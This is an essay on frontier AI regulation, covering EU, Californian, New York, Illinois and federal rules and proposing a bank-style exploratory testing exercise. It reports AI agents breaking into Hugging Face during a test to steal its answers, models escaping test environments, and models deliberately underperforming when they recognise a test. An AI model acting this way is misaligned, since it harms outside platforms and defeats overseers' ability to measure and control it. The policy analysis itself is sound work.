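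Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. Providers of the most advanced models have to do more, because these models may pose "systemic risks", such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. These providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce its risks. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, they must also evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods and report serious incidents. This wording allows the required methods to change as better ones appear, but developers and regulators may disagree about which methods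 are state of the art.

The Commission gave developers guidelines on who counts as a provider, a template for the training summary and a voluntary Code of Practice that helps providers show they comply, according to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the code's signatories. Over the following year, the Commission's AI Office received information from providers and held what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" about how they assess and reduce systemic risks.

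It is unclear what the Commission learned from this. Its account of the year lists no common weaknesses and does not compare developers' methods, and the Commission seems to have published nothing like the reports that followed the climate exercises. The guidelines, template and code contain instructions for developers, not the AI Office's findings. Developers' trade secrets are a good reason to keep the conversations private, but the central banks published useful findings without naming firms.

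The year was therefore closer to a grace period than to an exploratory exercise, which probably affected how candid developers were. A developer that could fix a weakness in three months had good reason to raise it in early 2026, because it could get advice and comply before the Commission was able to fine anyone. But raising a weakness that would take two years to fix would have alerted an authority that would soon be able to impose fines. The AI Office has tried to reassure developers by calling the dialogues its "first tool of choice", even now that it has stronger tools.

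The Commission also used the year to build up the staff and structures it needed for enforcement, and it appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. But the panel of 60 independent experts that supports enforcement first met only shortly before the powers began, so it could not have contributed much to the year of dialogues.

The AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, or fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. A poor test result can therefore have legal consequences in the EU, even though the Act sets no pass mark. The AI Office would have to justify each decision with evidence about that model, and a developer could dispute the test.

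### What the state laws reveal, and what they miss

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their own models. Legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to the California Assembly (2025). The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, according to another California Assembly analysis, so developers can choose their own tests and thresholds.

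Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that acting too early could entrench bad rules and that waiting could leave people exposed, so the law should first produce evidence to base later policy on. The case for an exploratory exercise is similar, but California can fine a company that refuses to supply the evidence.

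An incident in July 2026 showed how much evidence could go unreported under the law. During an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test, AI agents built on two of the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents joined the attack, which was essentially an attempt to steal the test's answers. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report.

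New York and Illinois have set a high threshold too. Both define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- someone gaining access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or altering or stealing them, with death or injury as a result
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage
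- a loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The first three wouldn't cover a break-in that injured nobody and did limited damage. The fourth might, but only if the agents had deceived OpenAI as well as attacking Hugging Face, and it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke. This is a serious gap in laws meant to produce evidence, because near misses are more common than disasters and authorities can learn from them before anyone is hurt. Authorities must publish anonymised, combined information about incidents every year, from 2028 in New York and from 2029 in Illinois, but these publications may contain very little if developers report only the worst events.

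OpenAI, which had once fought SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports. A developer can therefore be sued over an incident that it does not have to report.

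### When a developer's own promises become binding

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that all three state laws require large developers to comply with their own frameworks. In September 2026, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that such a failure might breach SB 53.

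This rule can indirectly give a test result legal force. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that can take over a company network until outsiders have approved its safeguards, while another promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards". If both release such a model without outside approval, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. Cautious lawyers will therefore prefer vague promises because, as in the ratchet effect, a developer that commits to more can be punished for more.

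New York has two ways to counter vague frameworks. California and Illinois ask a developer to describe how it "approaches" the listed subjects, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that New York is also creating an office with rulemaking power to run the law. The office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. It can consider requiring more reports without a new law, so it could respond fairly quickly if the first frameworks are too vague.

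The penalties are small relative to the revenue of large developers. New York and Illinois cap them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine for a first violation is therefore less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Bad publicity or a lawsuit under another law may worry developers more than the fines.

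### Preparing for the Illinois audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further than the other two state laws. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the developer, and its payment can't depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to all reasonably necessary material, then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

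The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, not how dangerous the model is. If the developer promises in its framework to run a cyber test before each release, the auditor can establish whether it ran the test and followed its own procedure afterwards. The auditor does not have to judge the quality of the test, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The law sets a penalty for skipping the audit but none for an unfavorable report. However, a report that the developer ignored its own framework would give the attorney general evidence of a separate violation.

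The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI has no settled equivalent of the standards accountants use for company accounts, and the law does not direct any state agency to write one. Two auditors could reasonably disagree about how many test records to inspect, or how large a departure from the framework counts as "material".

Illinois lawmakers moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 while amending the bill, according to the radio station My Rewind 93.5. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, this gives AI safety specialists roughly a year and a half to build expertise. About five months of that have passed since the governor signed the law in July 2026.

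California has made the most visible progress so far, mostly on who may audit. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and provides for standards on their independence and integrity. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state has until 1 January 2029 to set up the register. That is a year after audits become compulsory in Illinois. Newsom has since ordered state agencies to speed up work on both laws.

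The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed the two laws because national and international standards were still developing. The objection is fair about methods, but auditors may never agree on methods if nobody has to carry out an audit. Researchers have proposed graded levels of assurance, which would specify what an audit of a given depth can and can't conclude. Such a scale would help readers of the first Illinois reports, but Illinois has not adopted one. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. On this evidence, rules about auditors are developing faster than audit methods during the lead time.

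### A federal bill with compulsory tests and no pass mark

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would come closer to a compulsory exploratory exercise than any of the laws already passed. It would work as follows:

1. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Energy sets up a programme to test advanced AI systems. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold New York and Illinois use.
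2. Developers must take part and supply what the department asks for, which may include the model's code, training data and weights.
3. The department runs standardised, classified tests, including attempts to get around safeguards, and gives each developer a formal report on the risks it finds.
4. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department sends Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the results. It updates the plan at least once a year.
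5. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

A developer that refused to take part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day and could not release its system. Over the 75 days for which the ECB penalised Crédit Agricole, the fine would total at least $75 million, about ten times what the bank had to pay. But a developer that cooperated could release a model even if it had done badly. Congress would have to pass another law before a poor score could stop a release.

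Unlike voluntary testing, this design would not let developers opt out if they expected bad results. But developers would know that their results might lead to licensing, which the bill lists as one of the plan's subjects. They would also have to trust the department with their model weights, which a foreign government might try to steal.

The bill does not specify how long a test may take, or whether a developer counts as participating before the test is finished. If the department decided that a developer did not, a six-month queue for testing would delay releases by six months, whatever the results. The bill also provides no new funding (Chemical Facility Security News, *Review*, 2025), which makes a queue more likely.

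The same commentary calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to turn into active regulation. Compulsory disclosure backed by such fines is indeed already a form of regulation. But stricter rules are much less certain to follow, given that American regulators withdrew their climate principles two years after issuing them. Congress could also ignore the plan, which would be only a recommendation.

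The bill seems not to have advanced since the day it was introduced. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee that day as the latest action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. A broader draft from Senator Blackburn's office has sections with nearly the same headings on compulsory participation and an evaluation programme, so Congress may still consider the idea if the bill lapses.

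### Binding participation and binding results

These laws show that a government can require participation without giving the test score any legal effect. It can require a developer to hand over a model, supply data, report incidents or submit to an audit, and punish it only for failing to do so. Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release depends on the test, but the authority can check compliance with these duties even when methods are immature, as with the ECB's climate duties. For example, it can mostly rely on dates and records to check whether a company reported an incident within 72 hours, although the two sides may argue about what counts as an incident.

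*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly argues for starting with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Under this approach, however, a government could collect strong evidence of a danger and have no power to act on it. The EU avoids this problem by letting the European Commission restrict a model, though this could lead to disputes over the tests.

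California may be about to move in the same direction. On 18 November its government published recommendations for state-set safety standards, compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and a power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, but nothing the state learned from developers' reports under SB 53. That law was meant to produce evidence for later rules, but much of the evidence behind these proposals seems to have reached the public in other ways.

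Officials would not need a reliable test score to use a shutdown power, because they could act when a model is visibly attacking other computers. The recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A cap would be harder to enforce, because developers already use AI for much of their research, and the state would need an agreed way to measure how much of the work the AI had done by itself.

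## What an exploratory exercise for AI developers would involve

A government that wants to cap what AI models may do needs a measure that different testers can reproduce. An exploratory exercise could help produce one, because developers would run the same test several times before any limit depended on the score.

### What others have taken from bank testing

The opening summary of Judge's case study for Microsoft describes tests with consequences. It makes no recommendation for AI and proposes no exploratory stage, but two of its points also apply to an exploratory exercise for AI developers.

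Regulators hesitate to run a public exercise that might reveal bad news unless they can limit the damage. An AI authority that can neither delay a release nor help the companies at risk may choose a mild test to avoid having to announce a danger it can do nothing about. Banks also test themselves, and supervisors learn from this how well each bank manages risk. Governments learn little about how AI developers manage risk when government staff do all the testing.

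Microsoft's overview of the series that includes Judge's study is closer to the exploratory idea. It compares eight fields and contrasts strict testing before release, as in aviation and medicine, with bank stress tests and cybersecurity, where tests may serve more to produce useful information than to trigger enforcement. That description fits the CBES better than the American capital test. The overview also warns that early design choices are hard to undo, which is a good reason to try a test before writing it into law. Microsoft develops AI and would benefit from tests without enforcement, so its emphasis calls for some caution.

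*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) comes closest to a two-stage plan. It proposes a voluntary pilot for developers that would later become a statutory regime. The scheme would cover models that developers use internally, often before anyone outside the company has access.

Mehta scores a model's potential for damage by multiplying its effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously it acts and one for how many systems and users it reaches. A model with 100 units of compute, an autonomy factor of 0.8 and a reach factor of 0.5 would score 40. Cutting the reach factor to 0.1 would lower the score to 8. A higher score calls for larger "buffers", meaning more money, time and independent audits devoted to safety.

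Mehta also counts the hours experts have spent attacking a model, and gives less weight to hours with little access. A thousand hours by fully independent testers count in full if the testers could examine the model's internals, but count as only 200 if they could only send it prompts. Mehta calls these weights placeholders. Another proposed score measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. It depends on tests that may turn out to be as unreliable as the banks' loss estimates, and several teams would have to score the same model to find out.

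### From one question to a published report

An exercise for AI developers could run as follows:

1. The authority chooses one risk and writes one question about it.
2. It gives every developer the same simulated setting and the same form to fill in.
3. Each developer tests the most capable model it has, released or not, and also a reference model that all of them share.
4. The authority's own staff test the reference model too, and compare all the answers.
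5. The authority tells each developer privately how its methods differed from the others'.
6. Everyone repeats the test with a procedure that the authority has now fixed.
7. The authority publishes the lessons and announces what happens next.

A broad exercise might teach very little, so the exercise could be limited to one risk, even though that leaves a lot out. In a Singaporean pilot, 17 sets of participants tested applications built on generative AI. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that running tests and computing numbers was easy, but knowing which tests to run and how to interpret them was harder. Hacking would be a sensible place to start, because success is easy to score and testers can isolate a simulated network from the internet. The exercise might measure how often a model that starts outside a company's network, without a password, can copy a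 marked file from inside it within ten hours.

The form could build on a worksheet from *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and the US standards institute that houses CAISI, found that AI evaluations often can't be compared because testers don't explain how they chose their scenarios. The worksheet covers the use, the sector, the users, the intended outcome, the expected good and bad effects, and the measures of success. The researchers tried it on financial services and expanded six uses, such as drafting credit memos, into 107 detailed scenarios. People checked the AI-written drafts at each stage.

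For a test of hacking ability, developers would also have to state the model version, which safeguards were on, the tools and time the model had, the number of attempts and exactly what counted as success. The authority should also ask who in the company saw the result and who could have delayed a release because of it, much as the Bank of England asked about board approval. These answers would be useful to the authority even if it could not use any of the scores.

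One question on the form could be a reverse stress test, in which a firm assumes that it has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. A developer could assume that its model had hacked into a hospital and list the safeguards that must have failed. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research centre at the London School of Economics, calls exploratory scenarios and reverse stress tests excellent tools and wants bank supervisors to use both more. It also recommends that supervisors and banks each build their own models and run their tests at the same time. Doing the same for AI would give the authority its own result to fall back on if all the developers erred in the same direction.

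The reference model is the most important part of the design because, when all developers test the same model, differences in their scores can come only from method or chance. If each developer tested a different model, nobody could tell whether the models or the methods caused the differences. The Bank of England could discover the tenfold spread in the CBES only because some banks happened to lend to the same companies, whereas an AI authority can plan from the start for developers to test the same model.

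An open-weight model would suit this purpose, since every developer could run it without asking a competitor for access. Ideally none of the participants would have made it, so that a bad score would not embarrass any of them. However, the best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier, and newer models may be harder to test. Mehta cites evidence that some frontier models recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it. A procedure that works well on the reference model could therefore miss abilities that a newer one hides.

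### Five teams test the same model

Suppose five developers each make 100 attempts with the reference model, and their success rates range from 12% to 60%. The authority reviews their forms, finds the differences in method, and sets a procedure for the second round.

| Team | First round | How the team tested | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | Stopped every run after two hours | 33% |
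| B | 20% | Gave the model no tool for scanning the network | 31% |
| C | 35% | One ten-hour run per attempt, with all tools | 36% |
| D | 50% | Counted access to any internal server as success | 35% |
| E | 60% | Allowed two runs per attempt and counted the better one | 38% |

If a law had barred any model that scored above 40%, the same model would have passed three times and failed twice based on the first-round scores. A developer that could choose its tester would have hired A.

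Chance doesn't explain the spread. With 100 attempts and a true success rate of 35%, about 95% of results would fall between 26% and 44%, so it is unlikely that four of the five teams would fall outside that range by chance. With only ten attempts each, chance could easily produce a spread this wide, so the form has to ask for the number of attempts.

The teams' different methods can explain their different results. If only a third of the model's successful runs finish within two hours, A's time limit reduces a rate of 35% to about 12%. E's rule raises the rate, because a model that fails 65% of single runs will fail both of two independent runs only about 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65), so E should see a success rate of about 58%. Neither team made a mistake, but they measured different things, and a law that mentioned only "the success rate" would have allowed both methods.

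In the second round, all five teams give the model ten hours, the same tools and one run per attempt, and they count only a copy of the marked file as success. Each team makes 200 attempts. The results now range from 31% to 38%, and all five teams pass the model. Chance alone would typically spread five such results over about eight percentage points, so the seven-point range is no sign that the teams' methods still differ.

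Even now, no team could be sure by itself that the model was below the limit. With 200 attempts, E's 38% is compatible with a true rate between about 31% and 45%. Together, the five teams' 1,000 attempts give 34.6%, with a margin of error of about three points, which is clearly below the 40% limit. A legal limit would therefore have to specify the number of attempts and the required certainty as well as the percentage.

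The reference model also helps interpret the results developers report for their own models. Suppose that in the first round A measured 18% for its own model and E measured 50% for its own. A's model is probably the better hacker despite its lower score, because it did better than the reference model under A's strict rules, while E's did worse than the reference model under E's generous ones. This correction is rough, because a short time limit may hold back one model more than another.

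Computing costs would be modest. In AISI's Zero Energy test, the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. At that price, all 1,500 attempts on the reference model would cost about $250,000. Skilled staff would be harder to find, and they would be needed to build the network, read the forms and work out why A and E disagree.

### What agreement leaves open

The teams agreed in the second round partly because the procedure had removed choices that matter outside the test. A real attacker can try again, and at 35% per attempt, five independent attempts would produce at least one success about 88% of the time. Attempts on the same network would not be fully independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a model that passes at 35% may still be very useful to a patient criminal. But a simulated network without defenders is easier to rob than a bank with an alert security team, against which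 the model might succeed only 5% of the time. The 40% limit could therefore be much too lax or much too strict, and we can't tell which from five matching results.

Choong and colleagues think unrealistic scenarios partly explain why AI systems often do worse in real use than in the laboratory. They also consider it an open research question how similar two scenarios must be for their results to be validly compared. The authority could partly check its own scenario against real incidents, since the test must be missing something if models that have broken into real companies score poorly on it.

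Agreement can also be artificial. If the authority tells the teams that the middle result was 35%, teams A and E may adjust their work until their results are close to it, perhaps without noticing. The private feedback should therefore cover methods and leave out other teams' scores. A sixth team that knows nothing about the first round should also repeat the test.

Each developer should also submit a second figure, from whatever method it thinks gets the best performance from the model. If the fixed procedure gives 35% and two teams reach 70% by their own methods, the authority knows that its procedure gives only a lower bound on what the models can do. This would also preserve some of the freedom that the Bank of England valued in the CBES, while keeping the comparable figure.

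### Terms for moving to binding rules

British climate supervision had no enforced deadlines after the CBES. An AI authority could avoid this by publishing its terms before the first round, when developers don't yet know whether they will do well.

The authority would commit to a date, for example nine months after the launch, by which it must decide whether to introduce binding rules, run one more round or stop. It would publish its reasons by the same date. Allowing only one extra round would prevent the exercise from being repeated indefinitely.

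The terms would also set how closely the teams must agree before a score can have legal force. In the example, they could require all results for the reference model, including the sixth team's, to fall within 15 percentage points of each other in two consecutive rounds. With 200 attempts per team, results would fairly often miss a stricter ten-point range by chance alone. Developers who want to avoid a binding limit could keep their results apart on purpose, so the terms should allow the authority to proceed with its own procedure and results if the teams still disagree at the deadline.

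Duties to take part and to report, like those in existing AI laws, can come before this agreement, and only a duty to act on the score has to wait for it.

Someone must also have the power and the staff to take the decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed American framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Such a requirement would be weak if the agency lacked the capacity to keep up. In Britain, AISI could run the exercise, but a minister would have to answer for the decision and probably ask Parliament for new powers. The European Commission already has the powers, so the terms it set for the exercise would amount to a public statement of when it intends to use them.

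The last term is an exception for serious danger. The authority could promise that an ordinary bad score has no consequences, but define in advance a few findings that do. One might be that a model escapes from the test environment, and another that a model takes over the network even with the model's public safeguards switched on. The developer would have to report such a finding to the authority within a day, and the authority could then use whatever legal powers it has, or ask the developer to hold the model back.

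An exception weakens the promise, though perhaps not by much for a typical developer. In the earlier model of candour, a firm gains 2 from feedback and loses 10 if the authority acts against it. If a developer puts the chance of triggering the exception at 5%, its expected loss from reporting is 0.5, which is less than the gain, so it still reports. But a developer that already suspects its model is dangerous may put the chance at 90%, which raises the expected loss to 9 and gives it good reason not to report. Because the exception most discourages reporting by the developers it matters most for, the authority would need to test some of the developers' own models itself.

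### Four objections

Serious harm may occur while the authority is still learning, as has already happened on a small scale when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An exploratory exercise should therefore suspend no existing duty. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI disclosed that incident to the European AI Office and the public. Such reports should continue throughout an exercise. Governments can also require precautions that don't depend on a score, such as protecting model weights from theft. For a risk like biological weapons, where one failure could kill a great many people, these safeguards are not enough to justify delaying binding rules, and a government would do better to impose cautious interim rules and run the exercise alongside them.

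Models also change faster than supervisors work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei describes political institutions as very slow and notes that models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. An exercise that took almost two and a half years, as the CBES did, would be too slow to be useful. Two rounds in three months seem feasible, since each run takes hours and developers can make many attempts at once.

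The exercise would mainly test the method, which can remain useful after the models have been replaced. When a simulated network becomes too easy, the authority can build a harder one and run the old reference model on both. If the reference model scores 35% on the old network and 10% on the new one, while a new model scores 100% and 60%, the authority can still compare the models and connect the new scores to the old. Mehta suggests reviewing the reporting form at least once a year, with a faster route for new kinds of risk, and adjusting buffers over weeks or a few quarters instead of over several years, as in banking. That pace seems about right, but no public authority has yet shown that it can sustain it.

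A third worry is that the learning never ends, or ends without changing anything. *Stress Testing Governance* (2022), a law review article, recalls that months before Hurricane Katrina, American agencies simulated a hurricane striking New Orleans, and that the year before COVID-19, they simulated a pandemic spreading from China. The article concludes that such exercises too often failed to improve readiness much, because of a lack of transparency, oversight and imagination. A published date and a named decision-maker address the lack of transparency and oversight. They can't guarantee action, because a later government can cancel the programme, but they would make the cancellation visible and force someone to defend it.

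Anonymity is the hardest to provide. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If the authority reports that one of five participants had nobody with the power to delay a release, and three of them have already published their release procedures, readers can narrow it down to the other two. The authority therefore shouldn't promise anonymity it can't guarantee. It can publish everything about the reference model, which isn't any developer's product, and invite university and government teams to test it so that readers can't easily match results to developers. It could publish weaknesses inside companies only when at least two or three developers share them.

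Customers and possible victims have a legitimate interest in the results for developers' own models, and AISI already publishes such results by name. During the exploratory rounds, the authority could keep the developers' own figures private but continue to publish the results of its own tests separately, so that developers could not use the exercise to hide results the public would otherwise have seen.

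### Who wants binding rules now, and who doesn't

Some leading developers are asking for more than an exploratory exercise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the plan also includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a new model to help develop the next one, and would let the government block training or releases.

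In June, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent tests and to create legal authority to delay or block dangerous releases. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The rules would cover biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development.

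The risk assessments and embedded evaluators in these proposals don't need a settled test score, so they don't have to wait until an exercise has finished. Embedded evaluators would also improve the exercise, because someone with an employee's access can notice when a developer leaves an awkward result off its form. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. But the example of the five teams applies fully to a power to block a model because it scored too high. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave enough time for a round of testing, if the authority had its network and procedure ready.

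*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined Anthropic on the same day in calling for strict limits. Developers can more easily support limits in general than accept a particular test that their own model may fail. An exploratory exercise would test how far their support goes, and would require only access, staff time and honest answers from them.

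David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI czar and still a White House adviser, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI is "becoming a panic" and that developers are responsible for making their technology safe. The charge has a plausible basis, because large companies can afford compliance departments that new rivals can't, and a company already ahead loses less from a rule that slows everyone down.

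The thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal weaken the charge, because they would exempt a start-up with little revenue and a small research budget. Even some of the company's critics want regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

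Large developers would be most likely to capture an exploratory exercise while its procedure is being written. If the five largest supply the staff and the methods, the fixed procedure will probably resemble what they already do, and a later law would impose it on everyone else. The authority itself should therefore write the question, publish the procedure once the rounds are over, and let smaller companies and university teams show where it goes wrong.

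Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Constantin adds that strict European liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the producer was careless, which gives developers a reason to find dangers early without waiting for a regulator to perfect a test. But victims are compensated only after the harm, and liability works badly when the damage exceeds what a developer owns or when nobody can trace an attack to a particular model. It could also make developers less candid in an exercise, since a victim's lawyers might demand the forms. Legislators who want both liability and candid exercises would have to decide whether courts may use the forms as evidence.

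Others put measurement first. Choong and colleagues argue for openness about how testers choose and check their scenarios, and Microsoft's overview says tests should be rigorous, standardised and easy to interpret. This is convincing for a legal limit. A 40% threshold would have been arbitrary after the first round of the example, and lawyers for a developer that failed would have said so. But making every duty wait for better measurement would mean waiting for a science that has no obvious finishing point and that needs shared results developers have little reason to produce by themselves.

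According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders support a bill. The White House may resist it, but if Congress passes a law, that law could require an exercise with a fixed date for a decision and give an agency the power to stop a dangerous release in the meantime.
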